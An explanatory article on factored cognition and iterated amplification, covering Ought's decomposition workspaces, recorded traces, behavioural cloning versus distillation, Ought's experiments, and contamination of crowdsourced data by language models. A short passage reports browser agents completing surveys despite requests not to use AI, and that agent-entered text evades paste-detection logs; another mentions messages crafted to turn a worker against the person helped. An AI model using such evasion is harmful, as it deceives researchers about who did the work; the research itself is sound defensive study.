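# Training models to imitate human workers from recorded decomposition traces

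## Decomposition workers and the idea of imitating them

Some tasks are too big for one person to do well, or even to judge once done. One family of proposals for training AI systems on such tasks starts by splitting the task into small questions and giving each to a different person, who works on it without seeing the rest. Software records what each person saw and did. A model then learns from these records to imitate those people, so that copies of it can replace them. The main proponents in 2018 were Paul Christiano, then at the AI company OpenAI, and Ought, a non-profit research organisation. They wanted a way to supervise AI systems on work that no single person could check.

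Training needs a signal that measures how well the learning system is doing. A program can provide this signal by scoring a game of Go, and a person can provide it by labeling a photograph. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, called a task "beyond human scale" when a single person can neither perform it nor understand it well enough to judge an AI system's performance. One of their examples is choosing between two designs for a public transit system. A model could learn to copy human opinions about transit designs, but those opinions may be far from the best answer. It could instead learn from how transit systems fare in the long run, but each new data point would take ten years.

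### One tree and one worker

Their way out is to break the comparison up. Part of their breakdown, heavily pruned and reworded as questions, looks like this:

- Which of the two transit designs is better?
  - Which design is more useful?
    - Which groups of passengers does each design serve well or badly?
    - How many people will use it, and how many can it carry?
  - Which design costs less in total?
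    - What will construction cost?
      - What did comparable projects cost?
      - How does this project differ from them?
    - What will maintenance cost over the years?
    - How should the city weigh costs now against costs later?
  - What could go wrong with each design?

A decomposition tree consists of a question, the subquestions people asked to answer it, the subquestions of those subquestions, and all the answers. For example, to estimate the total cost of a project, one person might find out what comparable projects cost while another works out how the project differs from them. A person one level up then uses those two answers to estimate the construction cost, which is one part of the total.

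A worker is the person (or, later, the model) that handles one question in the tree without seeing the rest of it. Each worker has a workspace, which is everything they can see and edit. For the worker with the construction question, it contains the question, any notes they have made, the two subquestions they chose to ask and the answers that came back. This worker can't see the passenger forecasts or the risks that other workers found, and doesn't know why anyone wanted a construction estimate unless the person who wrote the question mentioned it. Ought's *Factored Cognition*, which introduces the organisation's project on splitting up thought, describes the contributors as agents "who don't know the big picture". Even the worker at the top of the transit tree sees only three answers and none of the work behind them.

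A tree of workers with narrow views can handle material that nobody could take in whole. Christiano and colleagues imagine a question about a hundred-page design document. Each worker opens only small parts of the document, and the hope is that the questions keep shrinking until each depends on a few isolated facts. For their training purposes, the breakdown can be inefficient as long as the answers to the subquestions help at all.

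The people in the tree contribute value judgments as well as labour. They decide, for example, how much a faster journey is worth against a higher fare, or what sort of risk a city should accept, and no external measure can settle these questions. Christiano and colleagues want the model to learn these judgments from how people combine the answers they receive.

The same narrowness can leave the main question unanswered. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports an experiment in which delegating subtasks helped with factual and reading-comprehension questions but failed completely at detecting deception. The subtasks brought out what a conversation was about, but the question of whether the assistant in it was behaving suspiciously was lost when the task was split. Some worker in the tree has to ask how the parts relate. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated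 amplification* (2018), a plain-language account of the method, includes such a question in its example, where a worker splits the defence of a computer network into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. OpenAI assumes that a person shown a piece of a task can name its parts, and that a person can do the smallest pieces directly, such as deciding whether one line of a log file looks suspicious. The first assumption failed in the deception experiment.

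### Why record the work

A tree of human workers can answer questions without any machine learning, but it is slow and expensive. Replacing the workers with models requires examples of what the workers do. Go players left move-by-move records of their games, but people who deliberate about a transit system mostly leave a report of their conclusions, without the steps that led to them.

Ought recorded workers so that a model could learn to imitate them. Training a model to think requires treating thinking as a task with data, and Ought wrote that the "only concrete way we know" to do this is to record people as they deliberate through explicit actions in narrow contexts. An action is one recorded move in a workspace, such as asking a subquestion, writing a note or giving the final answer. A trace is the ordered record of what a worker saw and the actions they took. Ought expected that a model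 could imitate what people do if it had enough traces, and that one could then scale up by applying the imitation repeatedly.

Existing records of people's thinking are still scarce. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* that people rarely set out their thinking step by step in natural settings, and that it is even harder to get many consistent records from the same person. So they used published papers by 217 AI researchers instead, mainly the introductions, though they acknowledge that discussion, revision and convention shape such texts.

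Recorded behaviour alone doesn't show the reasoning behind it. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, studied people learning video games without instructions. A player who keeps pushing an object may be experimenting, carrying out a solution, or persisting in a mistake, and the log of key presses looks the same in each case. The researchers therefore paid 64 participants to talk aloud while playing, and matched the speech to 136,876 game actions.

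Decomposition traces should be less prone to this ambiguity because many of the actions are sentences. When a worker asks what comparable projects cost, anyone reading the trace can see what the worker wanted to know. They can't see why the worker thought of that question first, or which others the worker considered and dropped, unless the worker recorded this in the notes.

In *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019) doubted that the way people usually solve mathematics problems would yield the most useful decompositions. They expected that researchers would have to find out which kinds of decomposition help most and then train experts to produce them. A dataset of traces therefore records people working in a somewhat artificial way they were taught.

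### Copying a demonstrator

The standard way to learn from such records is behavioural cloning: supervised learning that copies a demonstrator's choice in each recorded situation. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes it as a search for the parameters that make the model's actions differ as little as possible, on average, from the expert's. In symbols, the training procedure solves

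$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\,\big[\,\ell(\pi_\theta(s),\,a)\,\big]$$

where $D$ is the set of recorded demonstrations, $s$ is a situation, $a$ is the action the expert took in it, $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, and the loss $\ell$ measures how far the model's action is from the expert's. For decomposition work, $s$ is the workspace as it stood at some moment and $a$ is the worker's next action.

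The method long predates language models. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes an experiment from 1992 in which three people each flew a simulated aircraft 30 times along a set route. Whenever a pilot moved a control, the simulator logged the move and the state of the aircraft, which gave about 90,000 events. A learning program then turned each pilot's log into if-then rules, with separate rules for each control in each of seven stages of the flight. The rules flew the plane very smoothly, since the program had pruned away many of the pilots' inconsistent moves and corrections.

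Two difficulties in that experiment are relevant to decomposition traces. The first was working out what a pilot was reacting to. People take a second or more to respond and often act on what they expect to happen next, so the experimenters paired each action with the state of the aircraft some time earlier, and had to estimate how much earlier. A workspace largely removes this problem because, apart from general knowledge, everything the worker responded to was on the screen and is in the trace. The second difficulty was that a clone could fail entirely in a situation outside the range of the recorded flights. A workspace does not solve this problem, and a model that works in a tree will meet questions and answers that no human worker saw.

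### Why copy small moves instead of whole answers

Behavioural cloning does not require a decomposition tree. One could have a person answer a set of questions alone and train a model on the question-answer pairs. The model would answer roughly as that person would, which is useful where the person's answers are good. The person's answer to the transit comparison may be poor, and for harder questions there may be no answers to collect.

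Ought illustrates the limit with a thought experiment. In 15 minutes with a computer, you could answer some questions, but probably not one about spontaneously broken supersymmetry if you have never studied the physics. You could clearly do a lot more if, during those 15 minutes, you could hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, each of whom also has 15 minutes of subjective time and replies immediately. If each copy has 100 assistants too, the tree holds up to 10,101 sessions, or about 2,500 hours of thought. That is more than a year of full-time work, although no one in the tree works for more than 15 minutes.

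If a model imitates how a person works in one workspace, including asking subquestions and combining the replies, and not just the person's answers, then copies of it can handle every workspace in the decomposition tree. No copy has to be better than the person it imitates. The traces must come from people who had someone to delegate to, because a person who works alone never shows how to split a question or use the replies.

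This approach assumes that hard questions can be split into parts, which Evans and colleagues call a strong assumption. In its favour, Christiano and colleagues point to human organisations, which often outperform individuals even though their members have conflicting interests that copies of a model would not have. But employees learn on the job for years, talk to each other and usually have some idea what the project is for, while a worker in a decomposition tree has much less experience, contact with others and context. Organisations therefore show that divided work can beat individual work, but they are weaker evidence that it still does so when each worker sees only one question.

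### Copying the steps or copying the answers

Amplification means answering a question by letting a worker delegate subquestions to copies of a model or to other workers. Ought's setup, in which a worker has 15 minutes and 100 assistants, is one step of amplification. Each further level multiplies the number of sessions by up to 100, so even very fast models soon become too slow. Distillation addresses this by training a single fast model to give the amplified system's answers directly.

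Evans and colleagues illustrate amplification and distillation with a toy example. To multiply 384 by 19 using amplification, a model can split the problem into 300 × 19 and 84 × 19, solve each part (splitting it again if necessary) and add the results. Distillation then trains the model to go straight from "384 × 19" to 7,296.

So a tree can teach a model two quite different things. Step imitation trains a model to predict a worker's next action from the workspace. Distillation ignores the actions and keeps only questions and final answers. The construction worker's short trace gives these training examples:

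| Method | What the model receives | What it learns to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Step imitation | The construction question | The subquestion about comparable projects |
| Step imitation | The construction question and the answer about comparable projects | The subquestion about how this project differs |
| Step imitation | The construction question and both answers | The construction estimate |
| Distillation | The construction question alone | The construction estimate |

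The two methods are easy to confuse because they share a target, the construction estimate, but their inputs differ. Let $Q$ be the worker's question, $Q_1, \dots, Q_k$ the subquestions, $A_1, \dots, A_k$ the replies and $A$ the final answer. Step imitation learns $p(A \mid Q, Q_1, A_1, \dots, Q_k, A_k)$, along with the probability of each subquestion given everything before it. Distillation learns $p(A \mid Q)$. A step imitator can find the cost of comparable projects in its workspace, whereas a distilled model has to supply all the information that the subtree would have provided.

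"Imitating the workers" means step imitation. A distilled model imitates the whole tree as seen from outside, and it need not work the way the people inside do. Christiano and colleagues say that training discards the decomposition and that the procedure the model learns will generally not mirror it. They consider this freedom important because solving a problem in separate pieces is often much less efficient than considering it whole. But it also makes the result harder to supervise. In a tree of step imitators, an overseer who distrusts the construction estimate can open that workspace and see which projects went into it, whereas a distilled model provides only the estimate.

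Step imitation needs at least one run of the model for every workspace, and the number of workspaces can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Distillation avoids this growth in compute when it works, but it may well not work perfectly. Evans and colleagues note that a small neural network cannot learn to multiply large integers in a single pass, and that in general an exponentially large tree cannot be compressed into one call to a model. They also cite AlphaZero as an encouraging precedent. This game-playing program distils a vast search through possible moves into one network, which plays impressively by human standards, though not perfectly.

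Iterated amplification, which Christiano and colleagues proposed, uses both kinds of training. One model, the human predictor H', learns by step imitation to split questions and combine answers as the human H does. Another model, X, answers the subquestions, and learns by distillation to give directly the answers that H' reaches with the help of copies of X. As X improves, H' gets better help, so the answers that X learns from also improve. Evans and colleagues describe a version in which a single model learns to split questions, combine answers and reply directly, so the two kinds of training differ in what their examples contain and do not require separate networks. When OpenAI announced the method in October 2018, no human had yet supplied the training signal, and *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) still listed it among the techniques that researchers had proposed but not evaluated on realistic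 tasks.

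## How a worker's steps are recorded

Conversations are the most plentiful records of people thinking together, but they leave out most of the thinking. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who led Ought, encountered this problem while planning a system that could talk someone through a hard question, such as a legal or medical one. Ought's recording method began with his proposal.

### From the next sentence to the next action

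Dialogue systems in 2017 mostly learned to produce the next sentence from the transcript so far. But between two sentences, a good adviser may weigh several considerations, look up a definition and do a calculation. The transcript records none of these steps, so the model has to infer them from the sentence alone. Stuhlmüller (2017), in *Automating dialogs by learning cognitive actions on a shared workspace*, called this "remote supervision" and thought it hopeless for conversations that need much reasoning.

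He proposed putting the thinking into a workspace, an outline in ordinary language with notes on the conversation, open considerations and things to look into. The model learns a function $f$ from the workspace to the next action, which is to add, edit, move or delete something, or to wait. The program starts with an empty workspace and passes it to $f$. If $f$ returns "wait", the program pauses until someone else changes the workspace. Otherwise it carries out the action and passes the changed workspace back to $f$. Messages to the user are also edits. If the user is Alice, a note addressed to her is sent to her, and her reply appears underneath it. She doesn't see most other edits.

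Suppose an adviser makes twelve notes before sending one message. The transcript yields one training example, while the workspace yields thirteen, each with a much smaller gap between what the adviser saw and what they did next. If the adviser makes no notes, the workspace holds only messages, and the method is the same as training on the transcript.

The workspace also lets a person make a single edit that the model can't make, without writing the whole reply, and lets a separate program fill in a calculation or a database entry. Stuhlmüller suspected that several people editing a workspace together might give useful advice without any machine learning, in which case models could take over gradually.

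The drawback was that nobody had a dataset of workspace edits, whereas recorded conversations already existed. Ought's *Dialog Markets* describes a plan to pay for the edits. Users would pledge rewards for their questions, and a market would divide the money among contributors according to how helpful their edits were. Judging every small edit could easily cost more than the edit was worth, so Ought planned to judge a few in depth and predict the value of the rest.

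In this plan, many people shared a workspace, and Ought expected the same contributors to make several edits in a row because understanding a new conversation takes effort. This makes sense for helping Alice but complicates training, because a contributor who has followed her case for an hour has unrecorded impressions of her, and the workspace alone doesn't show a model which edits depend on them.

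### Contexts, actions and new contexts

By May 2018, Ought had a design that dealt with this. It calls a frozen version of a workspace a context, and treats the human as a stateless function from contexts to actions. "Stateless" means that the action depends only on the context, whatever the person did or saw earlier. A second function, the transition function, takes a context and an action and produces a set of new contexts. In symbols, with $c$ for a context and $a$ for an action,

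$$a = H(c), \qquad T(c, a) = \{c_1, c_2, \dots\}$$

When a worker asks a subquestion, $T$ produces two contexts. One is the worker's own workspace with a reference to the subquestion added, and the other is a fresh workspace for whoever will answer it. Applying $H$ and $T$ repeatedly grows the decomposition tree. Each action creates new contexts without changing the old one, so software that stores every context has a record of what the worker could see at each step.

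Each workspace also has a budget, which the worker divides among the subquestions and which limits the size of the tree. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* measures the budget in calls to a human worker who has 15 minutes per task. A worker with two calls left will ask different questions from one with two hundred, so the record should include the budget. However, the documentation for Ought's *Patchwork*, a small question-answering program from 2018, notes that contexts differing only in their budgets count as different, so a recorded action applies to fewer new cases. One remedy it suggests is to show workers the budget rounded to the nearest power of ten.

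Real people aren't stateless. Ought relied on the isolation between workers to make the assumption of statelessness nearly true, and added time limits of about 15 minutes per workspace and at most a few minutes per action.

Suppose one person estimates the construction cost of a transit line, notices that one city's accounts look unreliable, and then ignores that city's figures when estimating the maintenance cost. The trace of the second task would show the choice without the reason for it. Under Ought's rules, someone else estimates the maintenance cost, and they know about the accounts only if a question or an answer mentions them. A worker can still form an impression within one workspace without writing it down, but it can develop for at most 15 minutes and can reach another workspace only in writing.

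Workers still have their prior knowledge under these rules, so an engineer and a student may act differently in the same context. Ought acknowledged that treating all workers as identical was a simplification.

The 15-minute limit also rules out ordinary learning. Someone who reaches a problem halfway through a mathematics textbook has solved many easier ones and developed a feel for the subject. Somebody would have to write that feel down for a series of 15-minute workers, and Ought did not quite know how. It therefore planned to test the design on textbook problems, as well as on the sort of puzzle that people solve the morning after giving up.

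### Pointers and the size of messages

In Ought's system, a message consists of text mixed with pointers. A pointer is a reference to another message, which a worker can pass on without opening and which can contain pointers of its own. Without pointers, a worker could not ask why the protagonist of a novel crashed the car, because the question would have to include the whole novel. A worker also could not delegate writing a long essay, because the answer would have to include the whole essay.

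A worker who opens the pointer to the novel might see only a list of chapters, each another pointer. They can ask other workers whether each chapter mentions the crash, without reading any of the novel themselves. Much of the work resembles programming, because a worker applies an instruction to every item on a list without knowing what the items are.

In Patchwork, a pointer is locked until a worker opens it, and opening it is an action. The record therefore shows what a worker had actually read, not just what they could have read. Workers can also pass on a pointer to an answer before anyone has answered the question, and they wait only if they want to open it. This can go wrong if the answer turns out to be a refusal, such as "I can't answer that question", because the next worker may have been asked to multiply it by seven as if it were a number.

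Even with pointers, designers still have to decide how much text a worker should see at once. Ought's examples mostly used questions and answers of one or two sentences, which it expected to make automation easier. Short text probably helps because two workers are far more likely to face the same ten-word question than the same ten-page one, so a recorded action is more likely to fit a new context.

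Ought's other reason for keeping messages short is long-term security. A message might be designed to make its recipient stop cooperating with the person they are supposed to help, and a short message leaves less room for that. *Universality and security amplification* develops this idea and describes the hope that a group that breaks a big query into less complex pieces will be harder to attack than any of its members. But short messages also leave less room for explanations and caveats, and Ought guessed that the right size was somewhat larger than in its examples.

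### One complete trace

The table below is a full trace for the construction worker in the transit tree. The subject comes from Christiano and colleagues, the actions are the four from Patchwork (ask, open a pointer, replace the notes, reply), and the figures are invented. A word starting with # is a pointer. The worker starts with a budget of 20 calls, and each row adds to what the rows above it show.

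| What the worker can newly see | Action |
|---|---|
| Question: "What will it cost to build the line in #design?" Notes empty. Budget 20. | Ask, with a budget of 8: "What did lines comparable to #design cost per kilometre?" |
| The subquestion, with its answer #A1 locked. Budget 12. | Ask, with a budget of 8: "How does #design differ from the lines in #A1?" |
| The subquestion, with its answer #A2 locked. Budget 4. | Open #A1 |
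| #A1: "Three lines, at 30, 34 and 80 million per kilometre." | Write note: "Average 48 million per kilometre." |
| The note. | Open #A2 |
| #A2: "#design is 10 km long and at street level. The dearest line was in a tunnel. Only #design crosses a river." | Replace note: "Drop the tunnel line. 32 million × 10 km = 320 million. Bridge to add." |
| The new note in place of the old one. | Ask, with a budget of 4: "What would the river bridge in #design cost?" |
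| The subquestion, with its answer #A3 locked. Budget 0. | Open #A3 |
| #A3: "About 60 million." | Reply: "About 380 million." |

This record provides nine training examples for step imitation. If the software keeps only the question and the reply, there is only one example, and it doesn't show that the estimate depends on two street-level lines and a bridge.

Keeping only the finished workspace preserves the question, the final note and all three subquestions with their answers, but it loses the average of 48 million and the point at which the worker realised that a tunnel had distorted it. The bridge question appears next to the other two, as if the worker had thought of it at the start. A model trained on finished workspaces might therefore learn to ask about bridges before anyone has mentioned a river.

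The finished workspace also doesn't show when the worker read each answer. For instance, a reader can't tell that the worker asked the question about differences before opening #A1. Ought lists this as a limitation of Patchwork, noting that the stored workspaces don't show which pointers a worker opened and that recovering this information would probably require access to the whole history of contexts.

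Christiano and colleagues used simpler transcripts, which contain a fixed number of subquestions, each followed immediately by its answer, and then the final answer. This suits their set-up, in which each subquestion is answered before the next is asked. If the construction worker's steps were recorded this way, four of the nine actions would be kept, and the worker would wrongly appear to have read #A1 before asking how the design differed.

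### What recording does to the work

If a worker mistakenly averages in the tunnel and then corrects the mistake, behavioural cloning would teach a model to do both unless someone deleted the mistake before training. Ought wanted a model to take the actions that people would endorse after thinking about them. It said it was not trying to capture everyday reasoning, and it accepted that making thinking explicit would change how people think. Raw traces therefore only approximate what Ought wanted a model to learn, and somebody has to decide which steps are good enough to copy.

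Some of the reasoning Ought had in mind is very unnatural. A person can usually tell right away whether two sentences contradict each other, but a method that relies on this ability can't handle a language that none of the workers know. Ought considered having workers build up the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its phrases, using a very large number of small tasks and relying little on their own understanding of the language. It expected that finding the right breakdown would be much harder than answering the question. Nobody would work like this without instructions, so a model trained on the traces would largely learn the instructions.

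Ought also wanted workers to reason about method. A worker might first ask what approach to take to a problem, then ask someone to carry out the suggested approach, without personally deciding how to break the problem down. Most people would have to learn this habit too.

The choice of workers matters for the same reason. In an online comment, Stuhlmüller confirmed that Ought's early, small-scale experiments used people who knew what amplification was and what problem it was meant to solve. Ought planned to move from volunteers to contractors. A volunteer who understands the scheme may take care to write questions that make sense on their own, but a contractor may do so only if the instructions explain why.

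Recording people at their normal jobs would avoid some of this artificiality. Meta tried a version of this with software that tracked employees' mouse use, partly to train AI. But *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech used to track employees* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that the company was pausing the programme while it looked into security concerns. Mouse movements are also as ambiguous as the video-game players' key presses.

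### Workers who use language models

A project that hired online workers to produce traces today would have to check that the workers were doing the thinking themselves. If a worker pastes the question into a chatbot and the reply into the workspace, the trace records the chatbot's step as the worker's. This use of a chatbot also breaks the isolation rule, because the worker's action depends on a conversation that the workspace software did not record.

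The measurements so far come from online surveys and similar studies, where people also type short texts for pay. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on two platforms in July and August 2025. They flagged participants who copied survey text and pasted in outside text, pasted at least once per open-ended question, or admitted using a language model. These made up 8% of participants on Prolific, which caters to academic researchers, and 83.7% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online tasks. Xu and Malkin could not confirm any individual case, and some of the Mechanical Turk admissions may have come from people clicking at random.

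The Prolific figure is four people out of 50, but a larger sample gave a similar rate. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* compared logged keystrokes with submitted text for 928 Prolific participants from May to July 2025, and concluded that about 9% had used AI or some other outside help, despite measures to deter them.

Higher figures for Prolific usually come from looser measures. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a pilot in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question, which people also do for innocent reasons. In a survey of about 800 Prolific users, nearly a third said they had used language models in some of their survey work, according to Stanford's business school, but that question covered every survey they had ever taken.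 For a single Prolific study in mid-2025, 8 or 9% is the better estimate.

Keeping only the workers who give the best answers could favor those who use outside help. In the 928-person sample, participants who had such help outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations. Simple comprehension questions may be a more useful screen. Only 67.4% of the people whom Xu and Malkin flagged answered their comprehension question correctly, compared with 90.9% of the rest, even though current chatbots got it right. Xu and Malkin suspect that the flagged people used a model for the writing but clicked carelessly through the multiple-choice questions themselves.

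Speed is also a poor guide, although many researchers rely on it. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free text from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed answers written by language models, and nearly two thirds of the 44 named unusually fast completion as a sign. But the people Xu and Malkin flagged took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, though the difference was not statistically significant.

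Some model-written text probably ends up in datasets without a label. Among the 44 researchers, 56.8% had excluded suspect answers, but 13.6% had included them and treated them like any other answer. Xu and Malkin found that suspected model-written answers resembled each other more than human answers did. A model trained on contaminated traces might therefore predict the next step very well, which would make the data look good, but learn little about how people work.

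Simple countermeasures have mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked a new group of 50 Prolific participants to promise not to use AI, they flagged nobody for using it, but the numbers were too small to show that the request made the difference. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copying and pasting, but estimated that at least 27.5% of participants may still have used a language model. There, 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open-ended question, and another 13.7% left no keystroke data, which suggests that they had tampered with the survey's code.

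Disabling paste would suit a workspace especially badly, since workers have good reason to copy text from an answer into their notes. It would make more sense to log every paste and check whether the text was already in the workspace. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), which collected human judgments of posts about well-being, explicitly banned AI use, blocked known browser agents, and flagged participants who selected and copied text. It acknowledges that no protocol can rule out AI use entirely.

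Browser agents, which operate web pages on a user's behalf, can get around checks that look for pasted text. Xu and Malkin tested three in February 2026. Google's Gemini agent refused the survey in all 90 attempts. Anthropic's Claude agent often completed the ordinary version but refused all 30 times when the survey included a request not to use AI. Perplexity's agent completed that version 7 times out of 30. Claude's typing produced neither paste events nor normal keyboard events, so a log would show text with no record of how it was entered. That gap can serve as a warning sign until agents also imitate keystrokes.

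Prolific introduced its own checks for bots that month, and its chief executive, Phelim Bradley, reports 100% accuracy in internal testing. But a bot check doesn't catch a person who reads a chatbot's answer on another device and types it in. Xu and Malkin suggest screen recording as a last resort. In decomposition work, a recording would also show what a worker looked up outside the workspace. However, it intrudes on workers' privacy and would still miss anything done on a second device.

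## What Ought collected and what came of it

Between early 2018 and the end of 2019, Ought built several apps for decomposition work, gathered tens of thousands of human judgments and ran experiments with hundreds of people. It came closest to training a worker with a small model that learned from decomposition steps people had written and matched the person's step 15% of the time. Most of Ought's data doesn't record a worker's steps, largely because Ought chose to test whether people could solve problems by decomposition before trying to automate the work.

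### The tools and what they could automate

The simplest way to automate a worker is to have software store each context with the action a person took in it, then repeat that action when the same context recurs. This needs no machine learning, and it saves work if many contexts are routine, as when a worker applies an instruction to every item on a list.

By mid-2018, Ought had two prototypes. Mosaic was a web app for building trees of questions and answers with pointers, but Ought reported that it had no automation and could not yet divide work among several users. Patchwork, a command-line program, was meant to provide a foundation for both features. Building it convinced Ought that it had started on Mosaic too early and would have to rewrite much of the app.

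At the end of the year, Ought (2018) described a successor to Patchwork called Affable, which could reuse recorded actions. Its developer, Derek Elkins, tested it on the lambda calculus, a tiny formal language that can express any computation. Elkins worked through two short expressions by asking and answering questions, after which Affable could evaluate any expression without help. A few human actions can therefore automate an unlimited amount of work if every step follows a fixed rule. However, a question about a particular transit system will rarely match a stored context exactly, so recorded actions can seldom be reused to answer it.

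Mosaic, meanwhile, gained a scheduler that let several people work on the same tree, but it still had no automation, so it could not reuse their actions. Ought expected to combine the two lines of work later.

In his May 2018 talk, Stuhlmüller said that anything beyond basic automation was out of scope for Ought for now. He didn't expect machine learning to replace workers on general questions any time soon, and it was still an open question whether people could split up hard thinking at all. In December, Ought was still not actively working on machine learning projects, though it had begun collaborating with William Saunders, then a student at the University of Toronto.

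### Predicting slow judgments

Ought had already tried one machine learning project, with researchers at the University of Oxford. A model that imitates workers will sometimes be unable to predict reliably what a person would do. It then needs to abstain, which means passing the workspace to a human. Ought wanted to study this problem separately from decomposition, by having models predict what people conclude after thinking for a while. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* also presents the project as a simplified test of distillation.

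The obstacle was the time needed to collect data. If a judgment takes five hours of research, so does each training example. The researchers hoped to reduce this time by collecting many quick judgments and fewer slow ones, and using both to predict the slow ones.

*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) describes two main tasks used to collect human judgments on a website called ThinkAgain. In the Fermi task, named after Fermi (back-of-the-envelope) estimates, participants judged whether one quantity was smaller than another, for example whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, without looking anything up. In the Politifact task, they judged whether a statement by an American politician or journalist was true, and could search the web. Professional fact-checkers supplied the reference answers for this task.

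Participants answered with a probability, which they could revise as they got more time. For a Fermi question, they had 15 seconds for a fast judgment, another 60 for a medium one and another 180 for a slow one. For a political statement, the three periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. After a pilot on Mechanical Turk, the team switched to volunteers from social media because it couldn't find a payment scheme that rewarded effort without encouraging people to look up the Fermi answers.

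The Fermi data contained 18,577 judgments by 619 people on 2,379 questions, and the Politifact data contained 7,974 judgments by 594 people on 1,769 statements. In both datasets, the median participant answered only five questions. A third task, in which researchers rated machine learning papers for usefulness, did not attract enough volunteers.

The models had to predict slow judgments that the researchers had held back. If $h(q,u,2)$ is the slow judgment of person $u$ on question $q$, $\hat h(q,u,2)$ is the prediction, and $T$ is the set of held-back pairs of questions and people, the error is

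$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(q,u)\in T}\big[h(q,u,2)-\hat h(q,u,2)\big]^2$$

The researchers also simulated a dataset with few slow judgments by hiding most of them during training. In the most extreme version, only 3% of the pairs kept their slow judgment.

Most of the methods came from collaborative filtering, which predicts someone's rating of a film from the ratings of similar people. The team tried a nearest-neighbour method, a matrix method called singular value decomposition (SVD), and neural networks that learned a representation of each person and question. They also tried a Bayesian regression that pooled everyone's judgments on a question and ignored who had made them. For comparison, they calculated the error of always guessing 50% and of a "clairvoyant" model that was given the correct answer and predicted the average judgment for it.

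| Method | Politifact, full training data | Politifact, 3% of slow judgments | Fermi, full training data | Fermi, 3% of slow judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess 50% | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.138 | 0.138 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.127 | 0.133 | 0.115 | 0.134 |
| SVD | 0.124 | 0.127 | 0.102 | 0.112 |
| Neural network | 0.130 | 0.129 | 0.136 | 0.138 |
| Bayesian regression | 0.123 | 0.127 | 0.098 | 0.114 |
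| Clairvoyant average | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.111 | 0.111 |

With the full training data, the best method was the Bayesian regression, which had 10% less error than a constant guess on political statements and 29% less on Fermi questions. It used neither the wording of the question nor the identity of the person, and it did this well only because other people had already judged the same question. Evans and colleagues point out that such a model can't predict anything useful about a question no human has answered, and a model imitating a worker would often face such questions.

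The dataset was partly responsible. Slow judgments were more accurate than fast ones, but by less than the team had hoped, so there was little effect of deliberation to predict. Differences between people were hard to distinguish from noise, and the best two thirds of participants may not have differed in skill at all. Each task had fewer than 2,500 questions, so language models overfitted when the team trained them on the text. A probability for a true-or-false question also contains little information, especially since so many answers were close to 50% or 100%.

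Two team members, Ryan Carey and Tom McGrath, tried to predict the slow judgments by hand and did about as well as a simple model, which suggests the algorithms weren't missing anything obvious. A better dataset would have needed harder tasks, many more answers per person, and richer responses than a probability. Evans and colleagues also suggested recording the individual steps people take while deliberating, which was what Ought's workspaces were for.

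Ought concluded that the project had taken a lot of labour, including about 400 hours of Stuhlmüller's time, for relatively little scientific gain. It still thought the problem was important, but planned to return to it only with data from its own decomposition experiments, because results from Fermi questions might not carry over to workspaces. Ought did not report returning to it in its updates of December 2018 and October 2019. The judgments, the models and a program for generating more Fermi questions are public in a code repository, also called *Predicting Slow Judgments*.

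### Groups of people in trees and relays

In late 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour sessions in Mosaic, each with seven to ten participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In all but one session, they worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam, usually with 90 seconds per workspace. A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one or two hours of work when divided up, so the groups finished only a few. Stuhlmüller was confident the groups could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time, but said the sessions probably hadn't reached the hardest part of the problem.

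The 90-second limit made people frantic, and Ought came to prefer limiting how much they could read and write, for example to 400 characters per workspace. It also introduced "oracles", participants with full background information and unlimited budgets who directly answered the subquestions that seemed least informative. Oracles made the trees manageable, but their answers would be bad training data for a worker because they depend on information that the workspace doesn't show. A model trained to imitate them would learn to make up information.

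These sessions took about 50 hours of participant time, including some spent discussing strategy. Ought published trees from the sessions but did not regard the trees as training data. It said that decompositions meant for machine learning would have to be much finer and look more like algorithms.

A parallel experiment, Relay, had volunteers work in sequence instead of in a tree. Each spent ten minutes on a mathematical programming puzzle and left notes and code for the next person. Ninety-eight people signed up. They made 281 attempts on 40 problems and solved four of the problems. On one puzzle, a mistake in a single line of code remained through a chain of 41 players, none of whom had time to find it. The puzzles were also too hard for some players working alone, so the failures do not show how much dividing the work hurt performance.

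One outside reader of these results suggested a much larger system, modelled on the programming site Stack Overflow, with enough people available at any hour to answer a main question within three hours. Researchers could test ideas without waiting for a weekly session, and the app would generate a lot of training data. The reader assumed 15 to 300 workspaces per tree and one to five actions per workspace, and took into account that people who have seen one part of a tree can't work on every other part without learning the context. Under those assumptions, the system would need 600 to 36,000 users. A small team would need 5 to 15 months to build the software and another 1 to 22 months to gather the users.

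Stuhlmüller replied that Ought might eventually build something similar, but that it would have been a mistake to scale up any version so far. The experiments were changing from week to week and were meant to improve the method. This approach was probably right for Ought's research question, but it meant that the experiments did not produce a large, uniform set of traces.

### From doing the task to judging the answer

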